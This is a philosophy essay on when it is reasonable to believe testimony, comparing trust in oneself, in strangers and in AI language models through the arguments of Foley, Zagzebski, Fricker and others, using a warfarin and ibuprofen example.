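# Trusting the judgment of AI systems: arguments from similarity and from track record

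## Self-trust, trust in other people and reliance on machines

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and reasonable belief. One of its standing problems is when it is reasonable to believe something only because someone else believes it. That problem now extends to a new kind of source, AI systems that answer questions in fluent prose.

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The patient knows no pharmacology and cannot check the answer. A doctor says no, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A stranger at a bus stop and an AI system each give the same answer and explanation. What reason does the patient have to believe each of them?

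Trust in a doctor is easier to justify than trust in a stranger. In *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker points out that she can know her doctor went to an excellent medical school, and defer to the doctor on that ground, without any skill in diagnosis herself. A patient knows nothing so specific about a stranger, only that the stranger is a human being with senses, memory and reasoning much like the patient's own, who formed beliefs in much the same surroundings. People often act on little more than this. In *Universal Intellectual Trust* (2005), the philosopher Richard Foley mentions the nearest hospital and the side of the road people drive on as things we learn from others, and he counts people we have never met among our sources.

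The case of the AI system is less clear. The patient may or may not know how it has done on earlier questions, and it is not another human mind, as the stranger is. Foley and fellow philosopher Linda Zagzebski both hold that the stranger's being human does give the patient a reason to trust them, and both argue for this from the trust the patient already has in their own mind.

### Why some self-trust is unavoidable

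Someone who doubts their eyesight can touch the object, and someone who doubts a memory can look in a diary. But each check relies on another faculty, since reading the diary takes eyesight and recognising it as one's own takes memory. Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, finds plenty of checks within the set of human faculties but no standpoint outside it from which to test the whole. Philosophers call this problem epistemic circularity. As Fricker explains, the fault is that a person who began without knowing whether their reasoning was sound could never find out by reasoning, not that the conclusion appears among the premises.

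In the seventeenth century, René Descartes argued that his clearest perceptions must be true because a good God would not deceive him, but he relied on those same perceptions to prove that God exists. Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), thinks modern attempts to show that human reasoning is reliable fare no better. Donald Davidson, for example, argued that our simplest beliefs are about whatever causes them, so beliefs by their nature could not be mostly false. Foley replies that this argument is itself intricate philosophy, so anyone who wonders whether human reasoning is reliable may wonder about the argument too.

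Which faculties the circularity applies to is slightly less settled. Fricker regards it as beyond dispute for what she calls the core faculties, which are the ability to see that a step in an argument follows and the short-term memory that holds the steps in mind. For eyesight and the other senses, she allows that an independent proof of their reliability is at least conceivable, though she accepts Foley's view that none is available. Zagzebski's argument needs only the claim that nobody can test all the faculties together.

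People rely on their own minds without proof that they work. One argument that this is reasonable starts from the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. People cannot form any beliefs without using their own faculties, so they have no duty to stop using them, and using them is permissible. Fricker finds this argument implicit in Foley and endorses it, but concedes that it shows permission only in a weak sense. It clears people of wrongdoing without giving positive evidence that their faculties work.

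Foley adds a second stage. Once people have started to use their faculties, they can use them to examine those same faculties and resolve any conflicts they find. On his account, a belief is rational if it would survive the believer's own criticism on reflection, given the aim of having accurate and comprehensive beliefs. Many beliefs fail this test, which is why Zagzebski can write that "a circular test is better than no test". But Foley accepts that a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a machine, could pass the test and still be wrong about nearly everything.

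Reflecting on our faculties can also give us reason to distrust them. Foley notes that a sceptic can assume for the sake of argument that our faculties work, and then show that using them carefully produces evidence against them. Psychologists have in fact found that people are prone to certain errors of inference. Foley responds that people can and must learn to do better, but Fricker thinks he does not worry enough about the possibility of finding such evidence.

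Zagzebski makes a bolder claim for self-trust. Her book *Epistemic Authority* starts from the way people resolve mental conflicts without effort. Someone who believes they turned off the garden sprinklers, for example, drops that belief on hearing them start. Discovering that we can't show our faculties are reliable without relying on them also creates a conflict, and she thinks the most rational way to resolve it is to trust them in general. Replying to critics in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), she wrote that "self-trust is more basic than reasons", since without it nobody has grounds to think that their supposed reasons point toward the truth. In *Doing (Better) What Comes Naturally* (2015), Fricker identifies five separate arguments for self-trust in Zagzebski's book and disputes the idea that rational self-management consists in removing inner conflict.

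If self-trust is permissible because there is no alternative, that reason does not extend to other sources, since nobody is forced to believe a stranger at a bus stop or a chatbot. Trusting them needs a different justification. Foley and Zagzebski both propose similarity, in that other people have much the same faculties as oneself. Foley adds that other people also shaped most of one's beliefs.

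### Reliance, trust and faith

"Trust" covers several different relations, and the case of AI systems is confusing unless they are distinguished. Fricker starts with reliance. To rely on something being true is to take it as true when making plans, and to act in a way that will turn out well if and only if it is true. A driver who passes the last petrol station relies on there being enough fuel in the tank, even if the driver has never put the thought into words and even if there is too little fuel. As this example shows, reliance need not be on a person.

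Her main example is a garden that needs water while its owner is away. Suppose someone else has always watered it out of settled habit, so the owner makes no other arrangements. The owner has the same sort of ground for this as for expecting the sun to rise, because both have happened regularly and there is reason to think they will continue. Fricker calls this simple reliance.

In a second version of the story, the neighbour does not usually water the garden and does not much care whether the plants die, but when the owner asks, the neighbour promises to water them. The owner now expects this to happen because the neighbour knows about the promise, knows that the owner is counting on it, and will act for that reason. Fricker calls this reciprocal-trust-based reliance, and it is possible only toward another agent. She contrasts it with the case of someone who wants a piece of news to spread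 and so tells it "in confidence" to a notorious gossip, relying on the gossip to break the promise. Experience gives this person good reason to rely on the gossip, but the reliance involves no trust.

Epistemic faith is reliance without adequate evidence. For example, a person fleeing a predator might run onto a rickety bridge, the only way across a ravine, with no evidence that it will hold. The philosophers Rachel Fraser and Stephen Schiffer objected to Fricker that this person relies only on there being some chance that the bridge will hold. Fricker answers that the person relies on the bridge actually holding, because a chance would not get anyone across. Relying on it is sensible because the alternative is certain death. Such faith is usually unwise, and it is not essential to trust, since one may trust an old friend on excellent evidence of good character.

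On this account, self-trust is a case of epistemic faith. Faculties such as memory and eyesight cannot make promises or care whether they disappoint us, so relying on them counts as trust only because the reliance goes beyond the evidence.

Many philosophers reserve "trust" between people for cases where the other party has the right kind of motives. If they are right, AI systems are not suitable objects of that kind of trust, and a patient can at most rely on them, as *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) concludes. That seems correct, but it does not settle whether the patient should believe the answer about ibuprofen, because Foley and Zagzebski begin from a different kind of trust. Zagzebski describes self-trust as assuming that one's faculties are reliable and actually relying on them. She grants that trusting something ordinarily involves more, but uses "trustworthy" and "reliable"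 interchangeably for the purposes of her argument. On that account, a source without motives could still be trustworthy. A patient who knows nothing about the AI system lacks evidence that it is, but unlike someone on the edge of a ravine, they can ask a pharmacist.

### Egotists, egoists and universalists

One kind of evidence for trusting a source is its track record, meaning its past answers to questions whose correct answers are known. A patient cannot check a doctor's answer today, but someone may have checked many of the doctor's earlier ones. The doctor's degree partly stands in for such a record, because examiners saw the doctor's answers even though the patient never did. A separate difficulty is how far a good record on old questions supports belief in a new answer.

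The other possibility is that an opinion carries some weight before anyone has checked the source's record. An opinion has prima facie credibility if one has some reason to accept it unless there is a defeater, meaning something that counts against it. Fricker distinguishes two kinds of defeater. One is strong evidence that the opinion is false. The other is evidence that the source is unreliable on the subject, which leaves open whether the opinion is true. If the patient learns that the stranger also recommends magnets for heart disease, the stranger's opinion on ibuprofen loses its credibility, even though it is correct.

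Foley sorts people's policies toward the opinions of others into three:

- The **egotist** will not take anyone's word for anything.
- The **egoist** will take someone's word only on evidence that this person is reliable on the matter in question.
- The **universalist** treats everyone's opinions as prima facie credible, including those of people about whom the universalist knows little or nothing.

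Egotism is very hard to defend. Admitting that someone else knows a thing means admitting that it is true, so, as Fricker observes, a strict egotist must deny that anybody else knows anything. The serious dispute is between the egoist and the universalist. Foley defends universalism, while Fricker sides in substance with the egoist. She thinks a person with no firm opinion should accept another's view when there are empirical grounds to think the other an expert, and should give up a firm opinion only when there are grounds to think the other more expert than oneself. Zagzebski calls the egotist an "extreme" epistemic egoist and the egoist a "strong" one. She adds a "weak" epistemic egoist, who thinks that evidence of someone's reliability makes it obligatory, not just allowable, to take their beliefs into account.

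Interpretations also differ on how much weight the universalist gives a stranger's belief. On a modest reading, the belief is a little evidence about ibuprofen, which may not be enough for the patient to make up their mind. Fricker and Zagzebski both read Foley as holding the stronger view that, without defeaters, the stranger's belief is enough to justify believing outright.

In the patient's case, the egoist believes the doctor but not the stranger, while the universalist believes both. For the AI system, the egoist has a clear procedure: ask for evidence that it is reliable about drugs. The universalist has no such procedure, because the policy covers "other people", and whether it extends to an AI system depends on why it covers them.

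### What kind of source a language model is

The AI system in the example is a language model, a program first trained to predict text. Developers begin by collecting and filtering an enormous body of writing. For Claude Opus 5, which the company Anthropic released in July 2026, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the text at more than ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text came from web crawls, licensed collections, physical texts, the chats of users who allowed it, and the output of other models. During this stage, called pre-training, a learning algorithm keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to reduce its errors. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways of doing this with rewards. Developers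 reward outputs that people prefer or, in areas such as mathematics and code, outputs whose correctness they can verify. No one writes down the rules by which the finished model gets from a question to an answer. Engineers can read every weight and still be unable to follow the steps, a condition known as opacity. Researchers try to trace the steps, but according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most of their detailed analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the largest models have far too many internal features for anyone to work through by hand.

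The patient cannot rely on the model's tone either. Doctors often hedge when they are unsure, and patients learn to listen for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently although it was unsure. The model also made up facts slightly more often than its predecessor, though it was more accurate overall. Whether this amounts to a defeater for the answer about ibuprofen depends on how often the model errs about drugs in particular, so the patient still has to ask about its record.

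There are three views on whether an AI system's answer deserves any belief before someone has checked the system's track record. The first is that it does, because a language model learned from human writing and from human judgments of its output, so the likeness that supports trusting a stranger also supports trusting the model. The second is that the model earns some initial trust on some subjects, because it is like us in sharing many of our sources but unlike us in having no eyes, body or childhood. The third is that only a track record counts. Some who hold this view think that likeness supports trust between people but not trust in machines. Fricker's position suggests a more radical version, since she doubts that likeness gives much support even between people once the subject is out of the ordinary. If she is right, the patient has the same kind of reasons for believing the doctor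 and the machine, and of the three, the stranger at the bus stop may have the weakest claim to be believed.

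## The arguments for trusting people who are like oneself

Foley tests universalism by imagining a list of beliefs held by an unknown person, whom he calls Anonymous. Someone who reads the list learns only that Anonymous believes what is on it, and nothing about Anonymous's name, profession or past successes. Suppose one item gives the depth of a lake the reader has never heard of. An egoist would see no reason to believe anything about the lake. Foley thinks the reader has a reason to believe the stated depth, so long as nothing defeats it.

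The list also removes a common worry about strangers, that they may be lying. In *Self-Trust and the Authority of Others* (2001), the chapter of his book that discusses universalism, Foley separates whether speakers believe what they say from how their opinions should affect one's own. Politicians, salespeople and lovers all sometimes deny what they know to be true, but he mostly leaves that problem aside and asks whether a sincere opinion carries weight just because somebody holds it.

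### Foley's two arguments

Foley has two arguments that it does. He presents them together, but they support trust in different groups of people, so it helps to set them out separately. The influence argument concerns where beliefs come from:

1. A person trusts their own beliefs on the whole, without independent proof that they are reliable.
2. Most of those beliefs, and many of the concepts in them, came from other people.
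3. So the person's beliefs could not be mostly true unless those other people were reliable.
4. Many people alive now got their beliefs from the same sources.
5. So someone who trusts their own beliefs, but gives no weight to the beliefs of these other people, risks inconsistency.

The similarity argument concerns the faculties that produce beliefs:

1. A person trusts their own senses, memory and reasoning, again without independent proof.
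2. By using them, the person discovers that other people have much the same faculties and live in much the same surroundings.
3. If such faculties work well in such surroundings for one person, they probably work well for others.
4. So someone who trusts their own faculties, but gives no weight to what other people's faculties produce, risks inconsistency.

The influence argument starts from the fact that, as children, we take in beliefs from parents, siblings and teachers without much thought and then judge everything else against them. The similarity argument covers more people, since Foley thinks human intellectual equipment is broadly alike across periods and cultures. He concludes that "these commonalities pressure us, on threat of inconsistency, to trust one another".

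He calls this conclusion contingent, meaning that it depends on how the world happens to be. It also depends on what people have found out. As Fricker explains, the pressure to trust others comes from knowing that they are like oneself, so someone who had learned nothing from anybody, or who discovered that the neighbours' minds worked quite differently, would not feel it. Foley also suggests that the pressure is strongest for beliefs that depend mostly on the faculties and surroundings people share. Shared faculties account for nearly all of what leads Anonymous to believe that snow is cold or that rivers run downhill, but for much less of what leads Anonymous to believe that a certain company's shares will rise.

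Foley's position belongs to an old dispute about when to believe other people. John Locke, in the late seventeenth century, thought that other people's opinions add nothing to a person's knowledge, even when true, unless the person sees the grounds for them. David Hume, in the eighteenth, allowed belief on someone's word, but only because experience shows that reports usually match the facts, which makes him an egoist in Foley's sense. His contemporary Thomas Reid held that people are naturally disposed both to tell the truth and to believe what others say. Foley agrees with Reid that believing others is a reasonable starting point, but he argues for it from the trust that people, Locke and Hume included, already place in their own minds.

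### Zagzebski's consistency argument

Zagzebski keeps the similarity argument but rejects the influence argument. She points out that even if a reliable person got ninety per cent of their beliefs from a certain group, it doesn't follow that any particular member of the group is reliable. If someone has a hundred beliefs and got nine from each of ten people, one of the ten could have been wrong every time and ninety-one of the hundred beliefs could still be true. Nor does it follow that the group as a whole is reliable, because the beliefs people pass on may be more accurate than their other beliefs. For example, a teacher may be right about everything in a lesson and wrong about most other things.

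Her own version, in *Epistemic Authority*, is based on consistency. People trust their own faculties, and they should treat like cases alike. When they use their faculties carefully, they find that other normal adults have the same natural desire for truth and the same general powers. They are therefore committed to a general trust in those adults too.

Zagzebski sees a gap in this argument. Consistency requires people to assume that others are reliable, but not to rely on them. Someone can rationally think two newspapers equally good and read only one. Similarly, an egoist could grant that other people are as reliable as she is and rely only on herself. Zagzebski replies that this egoist gives up a vast number of truths only because they come from other people's faculties, so she must value her own faculties more than the truth. That is consistent, but Zagzebski thinks it is as hard to defend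 as selfishness in ordinary life.

She supposes that most egoists care about the truth and disagree only about how to get it. She tries to move such a person towards universalism in stages. An egotist, who believes nobody, can learn by perception and induction that other people are often right, just as one learns that the grass will grow. The egotist may therefore believe some of them while still relying on her own faculties, which makes her an egoist. But an egoist who judges by her own faculties that a source is good, and has no reason to refuse it, ought to believe it, and accepting this makes her a weak egoist.

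The last stage is the one that bears on Anonymous, because it doesn't require evidence. Even a weak egoist trusts herself before she has any evidence that she is reliable, because she needs her faculties to gather that evidence. She trusts herself most when she is being careful. If other people with similar abilities, in similar circumstances, take the same care, she has no basis for trusting them less. Zagzebski calls this care epistemic conscientiousness, and in her reply to critics she defines it as "using our faculties in the best way we can to get the truth".

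The resulting universalism is fairly mild. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds that the mere fact that someone believes something is always some reason to believe it, and a stronger reason if the person formed the belief conscientiously. That reason may not be enough for the person holding the list to settle how deep the lake is.

The reason can be stronger when more people hold the belief, but Zagzebski insists that they must hold it independently. If a million people took a belief from one person, their agreement may give no more reason to share it than that person's belief alone. For example, suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and people believe claims of this sort 60% of the time when they are true and 40% of the time when they are false. One person's belief then raises the probability of the claim to 60%. If five people believe it independently,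 the probability is about 88%, but if four of them copied the fifth, it stays at 60%. Zagzebski would not treat trust as one more piece of evidence in this way, because she thinks it gives a different kind of reason, one that does not add up with evidence. She applies the point about numbers to religion, arguing that belief in a deity among so many people in so many places gives others a reason to share it, though other considerations can defeat that reason. Anyone who finds this too generous has to explain what defeats the reason or where the general argument goes wrong.

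Her critics doubt that the argument establishes much. Charity Anderson, in *Epistemic Authority and Conscientious Belief* (2014), grants that most people are equally able to tell the time or see whether it is raining. In less mundane matters, people differ in aptitude and training. She argues that if consistency requires trust only about mundane matters, it poses little threat to egoism.

Anderson also sees a dilemma in conscientiousness. If the standard is easy to meet, nearly everyone is conscientious nearly all the time, and the advice to trust conscientious people changes almost nothing. If it is demanding, most people fall short of it most of the time, and we will seldom have evidence that a particular person has met it. People aren't even good judges of their own conscientiousness. A hard-working student may not know whether he did his best in an exam until the marks come back, and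 if he fails, he has a strong motive to tell himself that he did.

In reply, Zagzebski takes no position on how many beliefs a universalist would accept and an egoist would reject. She thinks the difference in attitude matters even when they hold the same beliefs. The universalist trusts other minds unless there is reason not to, while the egoist first requires evidence that they are trustworthy. She argues that the universalist's attitude makes people humbler and more realistic about their own defects. That may well be true, but it is a benefit of trusting others, not a reason to think they are right, which is what the egoist asked for.

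Matthew Benton raises a different difficulty in *Believing on Authority*. Zagzebski takes being rational to mean doing better what we do naturally. Suppose a man naturally prefers his own judgment and sees no obligation to trust everyone he believes to be trustworthy. Zagzebski calls him unreasonable if he cares about truth, but Benton points out that he might be perfectly rational by her own definition. She can still say that he cares about something else more than truth, but if he admits it, she can't accuse him of any further inconsistency.

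### Fricker's bridging principles

Fricker asks how a person could infer someone else's reliability from their own. They would need a bridging principle of the form "if I am reliable, then so is anyone who has feature F", where "I" is whoever is reasoning. How plausible the principle is depends entirely on what F is, and she considers four candidates for F.

In BP1 the feature is similarity itself. If my faculties are reliable, so are those of anyone similar enough to me in the respects that bear on reliability. Fricker finds this compelling without evidence but nearly empty, because people can't apply it until they know which respects those are. If the only respect that counts is having reliable faculties, BP1 amounts to the claim that people with reliable faculties have reliable faculties. Anyone who could identify those people could trust them without comparing them to himself or herself.

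According to BP2, if particular features F1 to Fn explain why I am reliable, then anyone else who has them is very probably reliable too, and I may treat that person's beliefs as prima facie credible. Fricker accepts BP2, but to apply it, people must find out that they are reliable, that they have the features, that the features explain their reliability, and that the other person has them as well. She notes that a lawlike correlation between the features and reliability would strictly be enough, but doubts that anyone could firmly establish one without a causal explanation. People may also find that no one else qualifies, or that those around them seem to them hopeless judges. In her example of a successful use, someone who knows that their own school taught science well can infer that another former pupil is reliable about chemistry.

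BP3 and BP4 would make this investigation unnecessary. According to BP3, if I am reliable, then so is any normal member of my species. According to BP4, if I am reliable, then so is any other rational being that thinks and acts. Fricker calls the idea that either is a necessary truth we could know without evidence "entirely without plausibility". She offers little argument, but a counterexample is easy to construct. There could be a world in which good judgment takes years of training and only one person has had it. Everyone else there would be human and rational, but most of them would often be wrong. Fricker does allow that any thinker must be able to form simple beliefs from perception correctly in at least some surroundings, but that is much less than general reliability.

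None of this refutes Foley yet, because he never claimed that BP3 was a necessary truth. He claims that, as things are, ordinary human faculties explain why a person is reliable. In Fricker's terms, he is using BP2 with "normal human faculties" as the feature. So the dispute is about whether those faculties are in fact enough to make people reliable.

Fricker thinks they are not. People start with similar faculties, but it matters how they train them and how carefully they use them. Her examples of what people want to learn from each other are what happened at an important meeting and which laptop is the best value on a small budget. Getting such things right takes caution, judgment or special knowledge, and people differ widely in all of these. Comparing others with oneself doesn't usually help either. We expect people who have lived in Australia to know about its weather and roads, whether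 or not we know anything about the country ourselves.

She treats the influence argument the same way, with a shared upbringing as the feature. The argument then supports trusting old schoolmates or members of one's own profession, but not a stranger at a bus stop. She regards this as trust within a clique, which is far from a universal policy.

But Fricker concedes that there is good evidence that other people are reliable about "very dull everyday stuff", such as the obvious properties of the things around them and the fact that they have bodies. In a footnote she grants that Foley's universalism holds for beliefs like these. She thinks this doesn't weaken her position, because nobody needs to learn such things from others. People bother to say what is surprising, and surprising beliefs are more likely to be false. (But she also notes that people are often more careful about what they assert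 than about what they privately believe.) Even for dull beliefs, she doubts that we usually infer other people's reliability from our own. She thinks we find out that they see and remember well by watching them at least as often as by comparing them with ourselves.

### Treating like cases alike

The argument so far depends on people believing themselves to be reliable, and some may not. A person can rely on eyesight and memory every day without having any opinion about how reliable they are, and a sceptic can rely on them while doubting them. Fricker therefore asks whether merely relying on oneself creates an obligation to rely on others. The principle, which she calls BP5, would be that people who trust their own faculties should trust the relevantly similar faculties of others. She reads Zagzebski as offering this argument.

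Consistency between actions is less familiar than consistency between beliefs, and it often depends on the reasons for acting. Someone who stays indoors on a hot day to keep cool acts inconsistently by turning on the heating, because wanting to keep cool is a reason not to. BP5 depends on a stronger requirement, one that holds whatever the reasons behind the actions. Fricker's example is a teacher who catches several children stealing from the stationery cupboard and is unsure whether the offence deserves punishment or only a reprimand. Having punished one child, the teacher ought in fairness to punish the rest, even if punishing the first was a mistake. Perhaps people who trust themselves likewise owe the same trust to others, even if they don't know that anyone is reliable.

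The first of Fricker's two objections is that BP5, like BP1, applies only if other people are on a par with oneself, and she has already denied that being human is enough to make them so. An egotist could accept BP5 and still trust nobody, by insisting that everyone else has inferior faculties. That belief might be ridiculous, but it would take evidence to show that, because BP5 itself does not rule it out.

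The second, deeper objection is that if people may rely on their own faculties only because they have no alternative, that permission does not extend to other people's faculties, however similar they are. She compares this to the bridge over the ravine. Someone who crossed that rotten bridge to escape a predator can consistently refuse to cross an identical one when no predator is behind them, because they no longer need to cross.

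Fricker argues that the teacher seems bound to treat the children alike because they have a claim to fair treatment. Where nobody has such a claim, treating like cases alike doesn't matter. A person who accepts chocolate on some days and declines it on others, for no reason, is capricious, but nobody minds. Fricker suspects that a similar moral idea lies behind universalism, the idea that we owe it to other people to respect their minds as we respect our own. She doesn't think respect can be a reason for belief, because a reason to believe something has to bear on whether it is true, and politeness or loyalty to the person who believes it doesn't. We can show respect in other ways, by listening carefully, looking into someone's credentials and being ready to reconsider.

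She considers one last option for the universalist. Once we know that other people are built to be capable of knowledge, we may have a moral duty to presume them reliable until we have evidence that they aren't, as a court presumes a defendant innocent. She rejects this view because it treats a moral duty as a reason for belief, but she thinks it may be what Zagzebski has in mind. Zagzebski's use of the phrase "innocent until proven guilty" gives this reading some support.

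The principle itself also has critics. *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms* considers the objection that people have no good reason to give their own experiences special weight. It concludes that the rules of belief do, at bottom, give each person's own experiences a special role, but that in practice people should mostly behave as if they did not. On that view, someone could reject BP5 and still trust other people about as much as a universalist does.

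### How far Foley and Zagzebski can answer

The rotten bridge example works against anyone who argues from bare reliance, but it is less clear that either Foley or Zagzebski does. Foley expects people to go on to examine their faculties, and people whose faculties pass the test then believe that they are reliable. Zagzebski builds an assumption of reliability into self-trust. Someone who assumes that they are reliable, and thinks that others are on a par with them, can't consistently assume that the others are unreliable. Likewise, someone counting on one of two equally rotten bridges to hold would have no basis for expecting the other to collapse. They can stop counting on the bridge once they are across, though, whereas nobody can stop counting on their own mind. Fricker could fairly reply that a forced assumption does not justify further beliefs, even if it never lapses.

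Zagzebski can also deny that her reason for trusting others is a moral one. She says we should trust people who are as well placed as we are to get the truth, and being well placed to get the truth bears on whether someone's belief is true. Her reply to Anderson about humility weakens this defence, but her original argument does not need that reply.

Fricker is strongest on the question of parity. Zagzebski requires equal trust only in people who have similar abilities, are in similar circumstances and take similar care. These qualifications make the principle much more believable, but anyone who applies them to a stranger must first find out a good deal about the stranger, and by then the argument looks very much like BP2. Zagzebski's weaker claim, that any belief at all counts for something, avoids this problem. But in the earlier calculation a belief counted in favour of a claim only because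 people were more likely to hold it when it was true. On subjects where popular mistakes are common, that may not be so, and a stranger's belief may then be no evidence at all. Zagzebski could call knowledge of the popular mistake a defeater, but the person holding Anonymous's list may not know which items are popular mistakes.

Fricker concedes more than she acknowledges when she grants the point about dull everyday beliefs. Such beliefs can matter to other people, contrary to what she says. A stranger needs only eyes and memory to know that the last bus has just left or that the path ahead is flooded, and this may be exactly what the listener needs to know. Fricker could say that we believe the stranger because we can tell that they were in a position to see the bus, and she does count where people have been among the grounds for trusting them. But we also assume that the stranger's eyes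 work, knowing only that human eyes usually do. That is a presumption in favour of people as such, even if we learned it from observation, as Fricker thinks, and did not infer it from our own case. It is also close to Foley's suggestion that the pressure to trust is strongest for beliefs closely tied to our shared equipment and surroundings.

The influence argument is also stronger than its critics allow. Fricker wants trust in others to rest on evidence about them, but much of that evidence comes from other people. The patient in the earlier example knows that the doctor's medical school is excellent because somebody said so. Fricker accepts that everyone goes through a period in childhood of uncritically believing what others teach them, and that as a result we can check our trust in others only case by case. She denies that this makes trust in others as basic as self-trust. She notes that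 even quite young children reject what an authoritative adult says when it contradicts what they can see, which suggests that simple perception does not depend on trusting adults. She may be right about perception, but the patient still relies on what others say about the medical school, and an egoist who tried to set aside everything other people had ever told them would have very little evidence left for picking out experts.

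Still, this shows only that people have to trust some others, and it gives no special reason to trust Anonymous or the stranger at the bus stop. Good eyesight and a good memory aren't enough to discover that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, so the stranger who warned the patient must either have studied the subject or heard the warning from someone else. The warning is nearly as reliable as a pharmacist's word if a pharmacist gave it to the stranger last week, but only about as reliable as a rumour if that is where it came from. The patient can't tell the source from the fact that the stranger is human, but can ask.

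## Whether AI systems are similar in the ways the arguments require

Foley accepts that people differ in how they think, but he remarks that these differences look small beside those between humans and ants, whales or bats. Someone who trusts their own eyes has some reason to trust a stranger's eyes, but this gives them no reason to trust a bat's hearing. The bat's hearing may be excellent, but they would have to study bats to find out. This supports his case for trusting strangers, but it also suggests that the case may not extend much further. A language model is further from us than a bat is in its origins and material, but much closer in that it answers questions in ordinary English.

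The similarity argument applies to an AI system only if the system has faculties and surroundings like the user's, and opinions of its own for the user to trust. The user would also have to know this, because on Foley's account the pressure to trust others comes from discovering that they are like oneself.

### What the bridging principles imply

BP3 covers only members of the reasoner's own species, so it gives nobody a reason to trust or distrust an AI system. People accept sums from pocket calculators, for example, though calculators aren't human. Fricker also finds BP3 implausible even for human beings, so it matters little that machines fall outside it.

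BP4 covers any rational being that thinks and acts, and an AI system might be one. Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT already is. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and conclude that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Sceptics point out that it makes things up and fails at some easy tasks. Cappelen and Dever reply that poor performance doesn't show that it has no mind. Children invent things, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they have said, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts and plans.

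Cappelen and Dever seem right that an AI system's errors don't rule out its having a mind, but this makes BP4 even less believable. If a creature can have a mind and still make things up, then a patient who learned that an AI system has a mind still wouldn't know whether to believe it about ibuprofen.

BP2, on which anyone who shares the features that explain my reliability is very probably reliable too, is more promising. Whether it applies to AI systems depends on what makes human beings reliable. If the explanation is their biology, such as the structure of the eye or the brain, then AI systems don't share the relevant features. But a machine made of quite different parts might share them if the explanation is what eyes and brains do, such as telling objects apart or keeping track of the steps in an argument.

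The neurobiologist Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, defends the second answer for intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, especially new ones. He points out that we think octopuses and crows are intelligent because they solve unfamiliar problems, not because their nervous systems resemble ours. He argues that we should judge machines by the same standard, and that critics who dismiss every success as mere imitation have made their view impossible to refute. He is right that the standard should be consistent. But scientists learned that crows are intelligent by watching them solve problems, so someone who judges AI systems the same way is collecting a track record rather than inferring from their own case.

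Describing a faculty by its function can easily amount to saying only that it gets the right answers. BP2 is then as empty as BP1, and the patient learns nothing until somebody checks the answers. A useful feature would be one the patient could recognise before knowing whether the answers are right, and that helps explain why they are right.

Learning from correction is one plausible similarity between people and AI systems. People become good at arithmetic partly because teachers mark their sums, and developers similarly reward language models for answers in mathematics and code that they can verify. Someone who owes their arithmetic to years of correction has some reason to expect good arithmetic from a system that has had far more of it. But this argument from similarity covers only subjects in which someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one soon enough to correct it. It also assumes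 that correction helps a machine, as it helps a child, to answer new questions and not just the ones it practised, and we can't establish that by thinking about children.

### Similar surroundings

Fricker notes that reliability always depends on the environment. Human eyes work well on nearby objects in daylight and badly in fog. The stranger at the bus stop is on the same street and in the same light as the patient. A language model receives what the user types or uploads, and sometimes what it can find by searching. A doctor might notice bruises on the patient's arm and ask about them, but the model has no information about them unless the patient mentions them.

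How much it matters that the system isn't in the room depends on the question. It matters little for a question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, because the danger is the same in every town. It matters more for a question about a particular patient. Murcia Carbonell (2024), in *¿Es la inteligencia artificial doxástica un igual epistémico?*, describes a taxi driver who compares his own route to the airport with the one on Google Maps. The app has traffic information from other drivers' phones, but the driver knows things that the app leaves out, such as that his car overheats in the city centre.

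The driver has good reason to consult the app because it has information that he lacks. Another driver with the same knowledge and experience could reassure him, but would seldom improve on his route. Similarity therefore has a drawback that Foley's argument leaves out. The more closely a source resembles me, the better my grounds for thinking it about as reliable as I am, but the less I am likely to learn from it. A patient who wants to know about drug interactions needs a source that differs from them at least in having more information about drugs.

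### Choosing the similarities that count

Everything resembles everything else in some respect, as Bell (2026) observes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy. A language model resembles a pharmacist in using the word "anticoagulant", a parrot in repeating phrases it has encountered, and a toaster in running on electricity. An argument from similarity therefore needs a rule for choosing which similarities matter. Bell takes his rule from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who set out three conditions for a good analogy between a familiar thing and a new one.

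Suppose researchers know that a drug lowers blood pressure in rats and want to know whether it will do the same in people. In this example, Hesse's conditions come to the following:

- **Material analogy.** The two things have observable properties that resemble each other. Rats and people both have arteries with muscular walls.
- **Causal condition.** In the familiar thing, these properties are causally related to the property of interest. The drug lowers a rat's blood pressure by relaxing the muscle in its arteries.
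- **No essential difference.** Nobody knows of a difference in essential properties or causal relations between the two. The analogy would fail if people had an enzyme that destroyed the drug before it reached the arteries.

Bell widens the causal condition, because epistemology is often concerned with normative properties, such as deserving belief. A good record is part of what makes an expert deserve belief, but it doesn't cause this in the way heat causes water to boil. He also narrows the last condition to differences that would break the link. For example, rats have tails and people don't, but this doesn't affect what the drug does to arteries.

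Fricker's BP2 covers Hesse's first two conditions, since it concerns shared features that explain reliability. A machine could share the features that make people reliable but also have another feature that makes it unreliable. Hesse's last condition makes this possibility explicit, whereas BP2 allows for it only with the words "very probably".

Bell uses the conditions to defend a method he calls modelling as a testifier (someone who tells others things). On this method, philosophers asking how to treat AI systems as sources of belief should reason as if the system were a human testifier, unless it obviously differs from one in a way that matters to the question. He supports this with a long list of paired features, some of which are below.

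| Human being | AI system |
|---|---|
| Testimony | Output in a convincing, human-like form |
| Fitting what one says to the listener | Sensitivity to the prompt and its context |
| Competence in a subject | Reliability of outputs on that subject |
| Track record | Track record |
| Bias or outside interests | Wrongly leaving material out of the training data |
| Ignorance | Gaps in the training data |
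| Having evidence | Relevant information within the algorithm's reach |

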